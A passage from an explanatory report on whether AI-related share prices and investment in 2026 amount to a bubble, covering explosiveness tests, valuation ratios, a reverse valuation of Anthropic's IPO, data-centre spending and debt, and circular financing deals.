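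A technology that triples dividends barely raises the false-alarm rate in this design. The simulated dividends fluctuate by about 10% per period, and less noise would raise the rate, since in the model for prices, halving the noise has roughly the same effect as doubling the hump. False alarms using the price-dividend ratio also rose, from about 10% to as much as 29%, when investors did not know how large the technology's effect would be and learned as they went along. This fits Pastor and Veronesi's argument about the late 1990s.

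The model therefore shows that a boom can trigger the test without a bubble, but the 93% to 100% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens to an index. It may be a better guide for a single company such as Nvidia, whose sales have multiplied within a few years.

### Correcting for technology

Chen and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which removes the estimated effect of technology from prices before testing them. For the AI boom, it works as follows:

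1. Choose a period assumed to contain no bubble, here 2006 to 2019.
2. Estimate how the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, moved during that period with three measures of technology: investment in information technology (IT), the number of patents granted, and total factor productivity, which is the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain.
3. Use the estimated relationship to predict the index for 2020 to 2025.
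4. Run the PSY test on the gap between the actual index and the prediction.

The index averaged about 17% below the prediction, and the test statistic was −0.28, well below the 1.81 needed for significance at the 10% level. Taken at face value, this means stocks rose less than the technology would justify.

This result did not depend on the adjustment. The ordinary PSY test on the same index, with monthly data from 1975 to 2025, also found no episode after 2020. It rejected the no-bubble hypothesis at the 10% level, but only because of the dot-com boom. Chen and colleagues again found no recent episode when they replaced the technology measures with consumer sentiment, expected market volatility or industrial production. Because the result holds under almost any adjustment, it is good evidence that the Nasdaq was not explosive after 2020 by this test, but it is no evidence that technology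 explains the rise.

A more serious problem is that a bubble can raise the measures of technology used to predict the price. The $130 share from earlier had a fundamental value of $100. If high share prices encourage companies to invest so heavily in IT that the prediction rises to $120, the gap the test measures shrinks from $30 to $10. In the 2006–2019 data, a 10% rise in IT investment went with a rise of about 23% in the index, so heavy spending on data centres would raise the predicted price a great deal.

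Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that their null result limits the size of any remaining bubble signal but does not rule out a bubble. The result held when they used technology data from three or six months earlier, and when they left out IT investment. Share returns also did not predict the technology measures between 2023 and 2025, although that check used fewer than 36 months of data. Omitting IT investment is the most reassuring check. Using data from a few months earlier does little to address the problem, because a boom can influence investment for years.

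The prediction also assumes that the relationship between technology and share prices is stable, and a statistical test rejected this. In the 1975–1990 data, a 10% rise in IT investment went with a rise of only about 4% in the index, compared with 23% in the later period. It is unclear which relationship, if either, applied after 2020. In the study's favour, the null result held for all 121 estimation periods that Chen and colleagues tried, with end dates from January 2010 to December 2019, but a version with nine explanatory variables instead of three did reject the null hypothesis at the 10% level.

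Finally, the adjusted test is not very sensitive, so it could easily miss a bubble smaller than the dot-com one. Applied to the dot-com boom, it gave a statistic of 1.95, just above the 10% threshold of 1.92. The statistic fell below the threshold when Chen and colleagues lagged the data or ended the estimation period in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990. In a simulation that combined a technology boom with a real bubble lasting 100 periods, the ordinary test signalled a bubble 41 periods before it began, while the adjusted test gave no signal until 84 periods into it.

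The results for individual companies are more informative because the adjustment changed them. Chen and colleagues predicted the share price of each Magnificent Seven company from its revenue and its research spending per share. Before this adjustment, Nvidia had the highest statistic, 4.16, with explosive behaviour from January 2024 to the end of the sample in March 2026. After it, Nvidia's statistic was 1.53, below the 10% threshold of 1.90. Microsoft's fell from 2.52 to 0.61.

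Tesla and Apple still showed signals after the adjustment, but these are weak evidence about AI. Tesla's came in 2020 and 2021, during the enthusiasm for electric cars. Apple's came in the early to mid-2000s, outside the years used for estimation, and the two variables explained only 41% of the variation in Apple's stock price.

The adjustment for Nvidia shows that its share price did not rise out of proportion to its revenue, but not whether that revenue will last. Nvidia's customers buy its chips partly with money raised in the same boom. If they are overspending, Nvidia's revenue is inflated too, and a test that uses revenue to measure fundamentals could miss a bubble.

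### Why the studies disagree

The adjustment for technology cannot explain the disagreement about the Nasdaq, since Chen and colleagues found no episode after 2020 even without it. The most likely explanation is the length of the windows. With 611 months of data, Chen and colleagues' shortest window is 50 months. Even the last 50-month window, which ends in December 2025, starts in November 2021, so every window that ends during the AI boom includes the 2022 slump. A slump inside the window lowers the estimate, as the crashes described earlier did. Sarkar and Wells started all their Nasdaq windows in 2020, with the same effect.

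A shorter sample allows shorter windows. For the 97 months that Basele and colleagues studied, the standard formula gives a minimum window of about 19 months, or less with weekly or daily data. A window that short can start after the slump and cover only the rebound.

Short and long windows are both reasonable choices. A short window can show that prices accelerated after late 2022, while a long one can show whether they accelerated relative to their level before the slump. Part of the rise after October 2022 only recovered recent losses, which is less worrying than a climb from a normal level. The evidence for a bubble across the whole market is therefore weaker than the evidence for explosive prices in particular companies.

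The dispute over Nvidia's 2024 bubble signal is about what it means. The signal persists when the frequency, thresholds or price measure is changed, and disappears only after an adjustment for revenue.

| Study | Sample and frequency | Test and treatment of volatility | Measure of fundamentals | Market index since December 2022 | Clearest signals in stocks since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
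| Basele and colleagues (2025) | Nasdaq and seven stocks, 2017 to January 2025 | PSY | Market and industry movements, for single stocks | Nasdaq explosive | All seven except Apple |
| Maghyereh and Awartani | S&P 500 and 12 stocks, daily, 2014 to January 2025 | PSY with bootstrap thresholds | Dividends | No episode in the S&P 500 | Nvidia, Meta |
| Sarkar and Wells | Nasdaq and 12 stocks, daily, to 2026 | Fixed-start test with thresholds for changing volatility | None | No episode in the Nasdaq | Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Micron |
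| Chen and colleagues, before adjustment | Nasdaq, monthly, 1975–2025; seven stocks to March 2026 | PSY with thresholds for steady volatility | None | No episode in the Nasdaq | Nvidia, Microsoft |
| Chen and colleagues, after adjustment | Nasdaq, monthly, 2006–2025; seven stocks to March 2026 | PSY with thresholds for steady volatility | IT investment, patents and productivity; for stocks, revenue and research spending | No episode in the Nasdaq | None |

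## Are AI share prices too high for the earnings behind them?

A valuation ratio divides a price by a measure of the business behind it, such as earnings or revenue. In 2026 American shares were expensive on the three most common ratios, and one ratio was close to its record from the dot-com boom. Yet by November investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit than a year earlier, because profit forecasts had risen faster than prices. The dispute over whether AI shares are overpriced is therefore largely about those forecasts.

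### Three measures

The forward price-to-earnings ratio divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. A $100 share with expected earnings of $5 has a ratio of 20. The ratio responds quickly to changes in a company's outlook, but it is only as reliable as the forecasts.

The cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, which Robert Shiller developed, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. Averaging smooths out good and bad years, but it also makes fast-growing companies look expensive. Suppose two companies trade at 20 times this year's earnings. If one company's earnings have grown by 5% a year over the decade, its CAPE is about 25. If the other's have grown by 15% a year, its CAPE is about 35, although a buyer gets the same profit this year for the same money.

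The equity premium is the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds. The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a crude way to estimate it by inverting the forward ratio and subtracting the yield on ten-year government bonds after inflation. At a ratio of 20, expected earnings are 5% of the price. If the bonds yield 2% after inflation, the premium is 3 percentage points.

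### The ratios in 2026

In *The AI boom* (2026), Andersson, Breckenfelder and three other European Central Bank economists write that the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) of the S&P 500 is close to its historical peak. Cryptopolitan, a cryptocurrency newsletter and a weaker source, puts the ratio at about 41, compared with 44 to 45 in late 1999. The median since the 1880s is about 16.

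The forward price-to-earnings ratio was further from its record. MarketMinute (2026), a market commentary feed, put it at 22.2 on 18 February, compared with about 25 in March 2000. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* chapter had put the ratio well above its median. By November 2026 rising profit forecasts had lowered it, though it was still above its median, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai on the Federal Reserve's report that month. The equity premium remained near the low end of its historical range.

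On the crude measure, the premium was even lower in 2000. Expected earnings were about 4% of share prices and inflation-protected government bonds paid slightly more, so investors got nothing extra for the risk of owning shares. At February's ratio of 22.2, expected earnings were 4.5% of the price, and the premium would disappear only if bonds paid that much after inflation. But bond yields rose markedly between the Federal Reserve's two 2026 reports, and higher yields shrink the premium even if share prices don't change.

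In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, the ECB was most worried about earnings forecasts. The foreword warns that current valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms". According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB thinks those expectations could fall because of disappointing news about AI adoption, or worries about financing or competition from cheaper models. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the bank on "extreme market concentration" in American technology companies. With such concentration, disappointment at a few of these companies could move the whole index.

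*Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ECB economists, shows that American indices trade at notably higher price-to-earnings ratios than European ones. Andersson and colleagues add that "old economy" companies dominate the European market. High ratios are thus mostly American, as one would expect if enthusiasm for AI is a large part of the cause.

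### Why the forward ratio can fall in a boom

Suppose a chip maker's shares cost $100 and analysts expect earnings of $4 a share, which gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 25. Orders then surge, and the share price rises to $180 while expected earnings rise to $9. The ratio falls to 20, so the shares look cheaper even though their price has risen 80%. If orders later return to their old level and earnings fall back to $4, anyone who bought at $180 will have paid 45 times earnings.

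Forecasts tend to be highest when demand is strongest, so the forward ratio is least reliable when a boom has raised profits most. Its fall over the past year could reflect either a permanent rise in profitability from AI or a temporary surge in spending that has inflated profits. The CAPE is less vulnerable because it averages ten years of earnings, so one exceptional year has only a tenth of the weight. But it also gives little weight to recent growth that will last.

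### What Anthropic's price assumes

The ratios above are for whole indices, but Anthropic can be valued on its own since it went public in November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate, its adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year before tax, so buyers paid roughly 200 times that amount.

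A ratio of 200 tells us little except that buyers were paying for profits that did not exist yet. A reverse valuation is more useful. It starts from the price and works out how large the business must become to justify it:

1. Investors who require 10% a year need $1.5 trillion to grow to about $3.89 trillion in ten years, since 1.10 multiplied by itself ten times is 2.594.
2. If the shares then sell at 25 times annual profit, profit must be $3.89 trillion ÷ 25, or about $156 billion.
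3. If profit after tax is 25% of revenue, revenue must be about $622 billion.
4. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.2 billion a year. It must therefore multiply by 9.3 in ten years, which takes growth of about 25% a year.

That revenue would be nearly twice what Nvidia is earning at its current quarterly rate. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth needed per year |
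|---|---|---|
| None | $622 billion | 25% |
| Investors require 8% a year | $518 billion | 23% |
| Investors require 12% a year | $745 billion | 27% |
| Profit is 35% of revenue | $445 billion | 21% |
| Profit is 15% of revenue | $1,038 billion | 31% |
| Shares sell at 30 times profit | $519 billion | 23% |
| Shares sell at 15 times profit | $1,038 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic issues 2% more shares every year | $759 billion | 27% |
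| 8% return, 35% margin, 30 times profit | $308 billion | 16% |
| 12% return, 15% margin, 15 times profit | $2,071 billion | 41% |

The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, so anyone who bought at the close needs growth of about 27% a year, more than buyers at the offer price need.

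The growth rate is the least far-fetched of the inputs. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would reach an annual rate of $622 billion in about 18 months. That pace is unlikely to last, and Mowshowitz considers the third quarter a slowdown. But Amazon set a precedent for a decade of rapid growth, with revenue rising from $34 billion in 2010 to $386 billion in 2020, or about 27% a year.

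The profit margin is harder to defend. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, a 25% margin after tax means about 32% before tax. That is nearly three times Anthropic's current adjusted margin, and adjusted figures often leave out real costs such as paying staff in shares. Amazon kept less than 6% of its revenue as profit in 2020. Anthropic would have to grow almost as fast as Amazon did while earning several times Amazon's margin, in a market where customers can easily switch models.

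A price of 25 times profit in 2036 is also generous. Under the earlier growth formula, if investors require a 10% return and a company pays out three quarters of its profit, its shares are worth 25 times next year's profit only if profit grows 7% a year forever. If profit grows 5% a year, they are worth 15 times.

The calculation leaves out Anthropic's cash and its spending commitments. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash, and subtracting that from the price would lower the required growth by about one percentage point. But the company has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it paid for this over ten years while revenue grew 25% a year, the bill would take about 29% of its total revenue for the period. At 10% growth, it would take about 68%, leaving little for staff, research or profit. Slow growth would also reduce the margin, so the assumptions in the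 table are likely to fail together.

I estimate that justifying the offer price would take a very good outcome, but not an unprecedented one. That isn't enough to show a bubble, since investors may reasonably pay for a modest chance of something far better. Whether or not the price is too high, growth much below 25% will disappoint shareholders who paid it, and Anthropic's managers now have to take that into account.

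### Are the reported earnings sound?

All of these ratios depend on judgements in company accounts, and the largest doubt is about how long AI chips last. A company that buys $60 billion of chips spreads the cost over their assumed useful life, which is called depreciation. It records a cost of $10 billion a year if it assumes six years, or $20 billion if it assumes three. If the company earns $50 billion a year before depreciation, its profit is $40 billion or $30 billion, and at 25 times profit its shares are worth $1 trillion or $750 billion.

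The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. If half of the $765 billion that Goldman Sachs's model gives for AI investment in 2026 goes on chips and servers, depreciation on that year's purchases will be about $64 billion a year over six years, or $128 billion a year over three. A long assumed life is plausible because old chips can still do less demanding work, and customers will pay for them while computing power is scarce. It would be harder to defend if there were a glut.

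Depreciation also inflates the industry's combined profits during a boom. Suppose the $60 billion of chips cost the manufacturer $20 billion to make. The manufacturer records a $40 billion profit at once, while the buyer records a cost of only $10 billion that year. Their combined profits rise by $30 billion before the chips have generated any revenue. If the buyer then stops ordering, the manufacturer's $40 billion profit disappears, but the buyer still records a $10 billion cost each year. A surge in investment can therefore look like a lasting rise in earnings even when both companies' accounts are honest.

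Chip makers carry some of this risk too. According to 樊's article, they often guarantee the future value of a customer's chips so that the customer can borrow against them. If the chips lose value faster than expected, the chip maker has to pay. The Federal Reserve warns that such companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

Gains on stakes in AI labs are a smaller problem, because analysts can see and subtract them. When a lab sells shares at a higher price, companies that already own part of it may record the increase in the value of their stake as profit. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's net profit of $21.2 billion included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic. That gain did not come from customers, and a fall in Anthropic's share price could reverse it.

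The same price rise had the opposite effect on Anthropic's accounts. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss of about $80 billion. Its cash flow over the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Amazon's gain and Anthropic's loss reveal little about how well the two businesses are doing, so operating profit and cash flow are better guides.

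### The case for the prices, and the case against

The best argument for current prices is that the profits are large and growing. Many internet companies had no earnings in 2000, whereas the big cloud companies have paid for much of their building from their own cash flow. According to figures from the ECB's November 2025 review, as repeated by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, large technology companies made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value and 20.8% of its earnings. Investors were therefore paying about 1.7 times as much for a dollar of Big Tech's earnings as for a dollar of everyone else's. If Big Tech's earnings grow 10% a year faster than the rest, as technology companies' earnings have done before, they will close that gap in less than six years.

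Those who think AI share prices are too high doubt that earnings growth will last. Forecasts for chip makers and the cloud companies that buy from them depend on customers eventually paying for AI. The ECB notes in its review that circular financing makes this demand hard to gauge.

Andersson and colleagues argue that share prices may fall even if AI succeeds and investors have been rational throughout. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, owning other companies no longer protects them, so they require a higher return. The $100 share from earlier, which pays $5 next year and grows by 5% a year, would be worth $83 if investors required 11% instead of 10%, even with the same profits. Growth of 6% would bring it back to $100, so prices need not fall if adoption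 raises profits enough. Andersson and colleagues think the higher required return has usually outweighed the gain in profits, and conclude that a correction is likely.

I think this is a persuasive reason to expect prices to fall at some point, but weak evidence of a bubble, since it implies that the earlier price was fair. The chip makers' and cloud companies' share prices look defensible if their present earnings are close to normal and too high if a spending surge has inflated those earnings, and the ratios don't show which is the case.

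### Ten-year returns and timing

High ratios have tended to precede poor returns over the following decade, as Shiller and the economist John Campbell showed in the 1980s and 1990s. Over ten years, a shareholder's return comes from dividends, earnings growth and any change in the ratio. If the CAPE fell from 41 to 25 over ten years, that alone would take about 5 percentage points a year off the return. This could happen without a crash if prices stood still, after inflation, while average earnings rose by 64%.

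The CAPE's record as a predictor of returns is uneven, though. At the end of 1999 it was about 44, and the S&P 500 lost roughly 1% a year over the next decade, even counting dividends. At the end of 2013 it was about 25, still well above its median, but the index returned about 12% a year over the next decade. There have been only about 14 separate ten-year periods since the 1880s, too few to pin down the relationship. The CAPE has also been above its median for nearly all of the time since the early 1990s, so anyone who waited for it to return to normal before buying shares would have missed most of the gains since then.

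A high ratio also doesn't show investors when to sell. Andersson and colleagues write that the timing of a correction can't be known in advance, and that if AI proves transformative enough, valuations could be much higher in future even after a correction.

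## Is AI investment running ahead of the revenue it needs?

Share prices reflect what investors expect from AI, while spending on data centres and chips shows how much money companies have already committed to it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the largest builders, expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. In the third quarter, three of the four spent more cash than their businesses brought in, which is common in the middle of a building boom. The investment will pay off only if revenue keeps growing fast for several more years. Deals in which suppliers fund their own customers make it hard to tell how solid the current growth is.

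### Spending and cash flow

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Since January, they have also raised their spending plans for the year.

| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
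| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to parts of the company other than AWS, its cloud business. Amazon and Google have both told investors to expect a large increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

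Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays its running costs and capital spending. The four companies together had $62 billion of it over the past 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

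Demand is strong for now. Chittum reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. This is good evidence that the data centres are being used, but weaker evidence that they will earn back their cost, which depends on what customers will pay for the same machines in 2030.

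### Borrowing

In November the Federal Reserve published its first close look at how companies finance data centres. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*; 樊). At that pace, the full-year total would be about $815 billion, more than six times the 2023 figure. This debt now makes up about 31% of the debt issued by financially strong non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

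The Federal Reserve also counted obligations that do not appear as debt on the accounts of seven large technology companies. The companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet. They also have another $2 trillion or more in take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the service, and in guarantees of the future value of chips and buildings.

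Meta is using leases in place of debt for its data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald reports that the projects should cost $41 billion, of which Meta will invest 20%, or about $8 billion. Other investors and lenders provide the remaining $33 billion, and Meta will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. This reduces the money Meta needs at the start but commits it to years of rent.

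The $3 trillion overstates the burden if read as debt. It is a maximum that doesn't discount payments due many years from now, and it includes guarantees, which cost nothing if the chips hold their value. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's own count is higher, at over $4 trillion. The two counts may differ partly because they cover different dates or companies. Google alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, whereas the Federal Reserve's figures stop in June.

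The subprime comparison is to the American mortgage crisis of 2007–08, when lenders discovered they did not know who held the bad loans. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt, and the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides". However, the large technology companies behind many of these projects are very profitable, unlike the households that defaulted on subprime mortgages. Smaller developers and the lenders who rely on them are probably the most vulnerable.

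Private investors also fund the labs directly. Stanford University's *AI Index* put private AI investment in the United States at $109 billion for all of 2024. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round. That included $50 billion promised by Amazon, which would pay $35 billion of it only if certain conditions were met.

### Railways and telecoms

The four companies' spending in 2026 equals about 2.3% of American national income, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. American telecoms companies spent about 1.2% of national income at the peak of their boom in 2000, and British railway companies spent around 7% of Britain's in 1847. By this measure, the AI investment boom is already bigger than the telecoms boom and about a third the size of the railway mania.

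The comparison is rough because the four companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI, while the figure excludes other builders such as Oracle. If only three quarters of the spending were in the United States, the share would be 1.7%. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve judged that the pace of investment could soon exceed the pace in the telecoms cycle, though the Federal Reserve may count investment differently.

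AI companies also have less time to find customers than companies in the earlier booms did. Railways carried trains for generations, and although telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed in 2000, much of it was used years later. By contrast, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment that it expects to last six years, so most of that equipment will be scrap if demand arrives ten years late.

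During the railway boom, shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising for two more years because companies had already started the lines. AI companies have made similar commitments, so their spending could stay high for a while even if investors lost confidence.

### What a data centre must earn

The revenue a data centre needs depends on what it cost, how long it lasts, what it costs to run and the return its owners require. A common industry estimate puts the cost of a site that uses one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, at around $50 billion.

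1. Using Google's proportions, 65% of the cost, or $32.5 billion, goes on equipment that lasts six years. The other $17.5 billion goes on buildings and power systems, which in this example last 20 years. Google gives a range of seven to 40.
2. The owners want a 10% return. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments can repay the cost with that return. They come to $7.46 billion for the equipment and $2.06 billion for the buildings, or $9.52 billion in total.
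3. A gigawatt used all year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, the electricity costs $0.7 billion. If staff, repairs and insurance cost another $1.3 billion, running costs are $2 billion a year.
4. The data centre therefore needs revenue of about $11.5 billion a year, or 23% of what it cost to build.

| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $11.5 billion |
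| Equipment lasts five years | $12.6 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $17.1 billion |
| Owners accept a 6% return | $10.1 billion |
| Owners require a 15% return | $13.4 billion |
| The site opens a year after the money is spent | $12.5 billion |
| Income from the equipment falls 20% a year | $15.5 billion in the first year, $7.8 billion in the sixth |

How long the equipment lasts matters much more than the price of electricity, because electricity is only 6% of the total. The last row is probably the most realistic, since customers pay less for old chips when better ones are available.

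The gap between $11.5 billion and $2 billion is itself a danger. Once the site is built, its owner does better to keep it running as long as revenue exceeds the $2 billion running cost. If the industry builds too much, competition could therefore push prices down by more than 80% before any owner shut down.

Applying the 23% to all of the roughly $730 billion of spending planned for 2026 gives $168 billion of revenue needed each year for that year's purchases alone. If the four companies spent the same amount every year, after six years they would need about $1 trillion a year. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the spending, so its share would be about $300 billion. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's forecast that AWS could have revenue of $1 trillion a year in five to ten years, which would easily be enough for Amazon to earn its money back.

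The cloud companies' customers must then earn enough to pay them. If every customer were an AI lab that spent half its revenue on computing, the labs would need $2 trillion a year from their own customers. Anthropic, one of the largest labs, currently earns revenue at an annual rate of $67 billion. The $2 trillion is too high as a forecast, because Google and Meta use much of their capacity for their own search and advertising, and many cloud customers do not use AI at all. It is also less than 2% of the world's income. A technology that businesses use everywhere could earn that much, but it is a lot to earn within six years.

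### A circular deal, step by step

Circular financing makes such forecasts harder to check. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a clear example in November 2025:

1. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Each records its stake as an asset. Anthropic records the money as capital from shareholders, which is not revenue.
2. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Azure. Microsoft books the revenue gradually, as Anthropic uses the service, and Anthropic books a cost.
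3. Microsoft needs chips to provide that computing power, and buys many of them from Nvidia. Nvidia books the whole sale when it delivers the chips, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years.

Suppose that the chips cost $15 billion and that the investors pay in full.

| Company | Pays | Books as revenue from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $10 billion for Anthropic shares | $15 billion |
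| Microsoft | $5 billion for Anthropic shares, $15 billion for chips | $30 billion |
| Anthropic | $30 billion for computing power | Nothing |

Microsoft and Nvidia book $45 billion of revenue between them, but Anthropic's suppliers provided half the money for its $30 billion bill, so it has to find only $15 billion elsewhere. An analyst who saw only the $45 billion would overestimate how much outside customers were willing to pay.

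Such a deal isn't necessarily improper, since Microsoft does supply computing power and Nvidia does supply chips. Under American accounting rules, a supplier that pays a customer more than it receives in return must subtract the excess from its revenue. So if Nvidia paid $10 billion for a customer's shares that were worth $7 billion, it should report $3 billion less revenue. But outsiders cannot easily check what the shares are worth when the customer is a private company.

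Circular financing is now small compared with Anthropic's other income. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole $15 billion that the two suppliers had promised. That is strong evidence of real demand, although some of the money came from start-ups that rely on venture capital, and some from cloud companies that use Anthropic's models in their own products. A better measure of demand would count only what customers pay out of their own earnings, but no lab publishes that figure. The ECB calls AI financing opaque because companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and fund one another.

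Deals with smaller companies carry more risk. As 樊 describes, a chip maker that guarantees the value of a customer's chips often owns shares in that customer too. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses future sales and the value of its shares, and must cover the guarantee at the same time.

### How private companies get their valuations

When a private company raises money, newspapers usually report its post-money valuation, which is the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares. If a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $50 each, it raises $500 million, and its reported valuation is 100 million times $50, or $5 billion.

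That sum treats all the shares as equally valuable, but new investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the company has an even chance of being worth $7 billion or $300 million. In the good case, every share is worth $70. In the bad case, the new investors take the whole $300 million, or $30 a share, and the ordinary shareholders get nothing. A new share is worth $50 on average, and an ordinary share only $35. Together, the shares are worth $3.65 billion, so the headline figure is 37% too high.

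In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev used the terms in companies' legal filings to make a more detailed calculation of this kind for 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that the reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. For 14 companies the excess was more than 100%, and 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion after the correction. A reported valuation can be too high without a bubble, even if every investor paid a sensible price, because the investors bought better shares than the figure assumes.

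The average probably does not apply to the largest labs. Protection against failure is worth little when investors think failure is unlikely, and even less if the company is about to go public, because preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares when it does. In June 2026 Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, filed to go public about a week before OpenAI did (Dina 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so buyers in the $965 billion round did well. That does not prove they paid the right price, since the later buyers may have overpaid too.

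Anthropic's valuation has grown more slowly than its revenue since September 2025.

| Date | Valuation | Revenue, as a yearly rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $67 billion | 22 |

The valuation rose about eightfold while revenue rose thirteenfold. This is evidence against the idea that buyers were paying more only because earlier buyers had paid more, but we can infer little from it about whether the revenue will turn into profit.

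OpenAI has not yet completed its own listing. It was valued at $852 billion in its March round, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), and in June it announced that it had filed confidentially to go public. By September it was seeking private money instead. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reports that the company thought it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 25% more than the $1.2 trillion investors had offered. Private valuations are negotiated, and different negotiators could easily have reached another figure.

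### Too few prices to test

Tests for explosive prices need a long price series, which the labs do not have. A lab may have had about ten funding rounds. With ten observations, the usual rule gives a minimum window of six, which contains only five price changes. The regression has to estimate a constant, the growth coefficient and the size of the random shocks from those five changes, so one unusual round could decide the result.

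Companies also choose when to hold funding rounds, which happen at irregular intervals. A lab whose prospects have worsened can cut its spending and wait, so that no lower price is recorded. The recorded prices would tend to rise even if the lab's value often fell between rounds.

Anthropic now has a market price every trading day, but a few weeks of daily prices are not much better. The Nasdaq's daily coefficient during the 1990s boom was 1.001. At that rate, the gap between a price and its normal level grows by only 2% in 20 trading days. If a share typically moves 3% a day, chance alone would usually move it by about 13% over the same period, which would hide the growth in the gap. That growth would be easier to see in monthly prices, but Anthropic will not have 19 of them, the minimum window for a sample of 100 months, until the middle of 2028.

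## Can hype itself be measured?

Prices and company accounts show investors' optimism only indirectly, so some researchers try to measure it directly, using companies' share sales, investor surveys and news articles. In late 2026 these measures conflicted. The largest technology companies had begun selling shares, which often happens when investors are very optimistic, but fund managers were making their largest monthly cut to technology holdings since 2006. One study of the financial press estimated the probability of an AI bubble at 97% with one model and about 40% with two others. A weakness of all these measures is that excitement also grows when a technology really is improving.

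### The Baker and Wurgler index

A sentiment index combines several signs of investor optimism into one number. Finance professors Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler built the most widely used one, which has six components. *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market* (Baker and Wurgler, 2007) defines sentiment as a belief about future cash flows and risks that the facts do not justify, which is nearly the same as hype.

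| Component | Link to optimism | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First-day returns of newly listed companies | Eager buyers bid up new shares | 0.29 |
| Number of new listings | Companies go public when buyers are eager | 0.24 |
| Trading volume | Optimists trade more than pessimists, because betting on a fall is costly | 0.23 |
| Shares as a proportion of all new shares and debt | Companies sell shares when the price is high | 0.23 |
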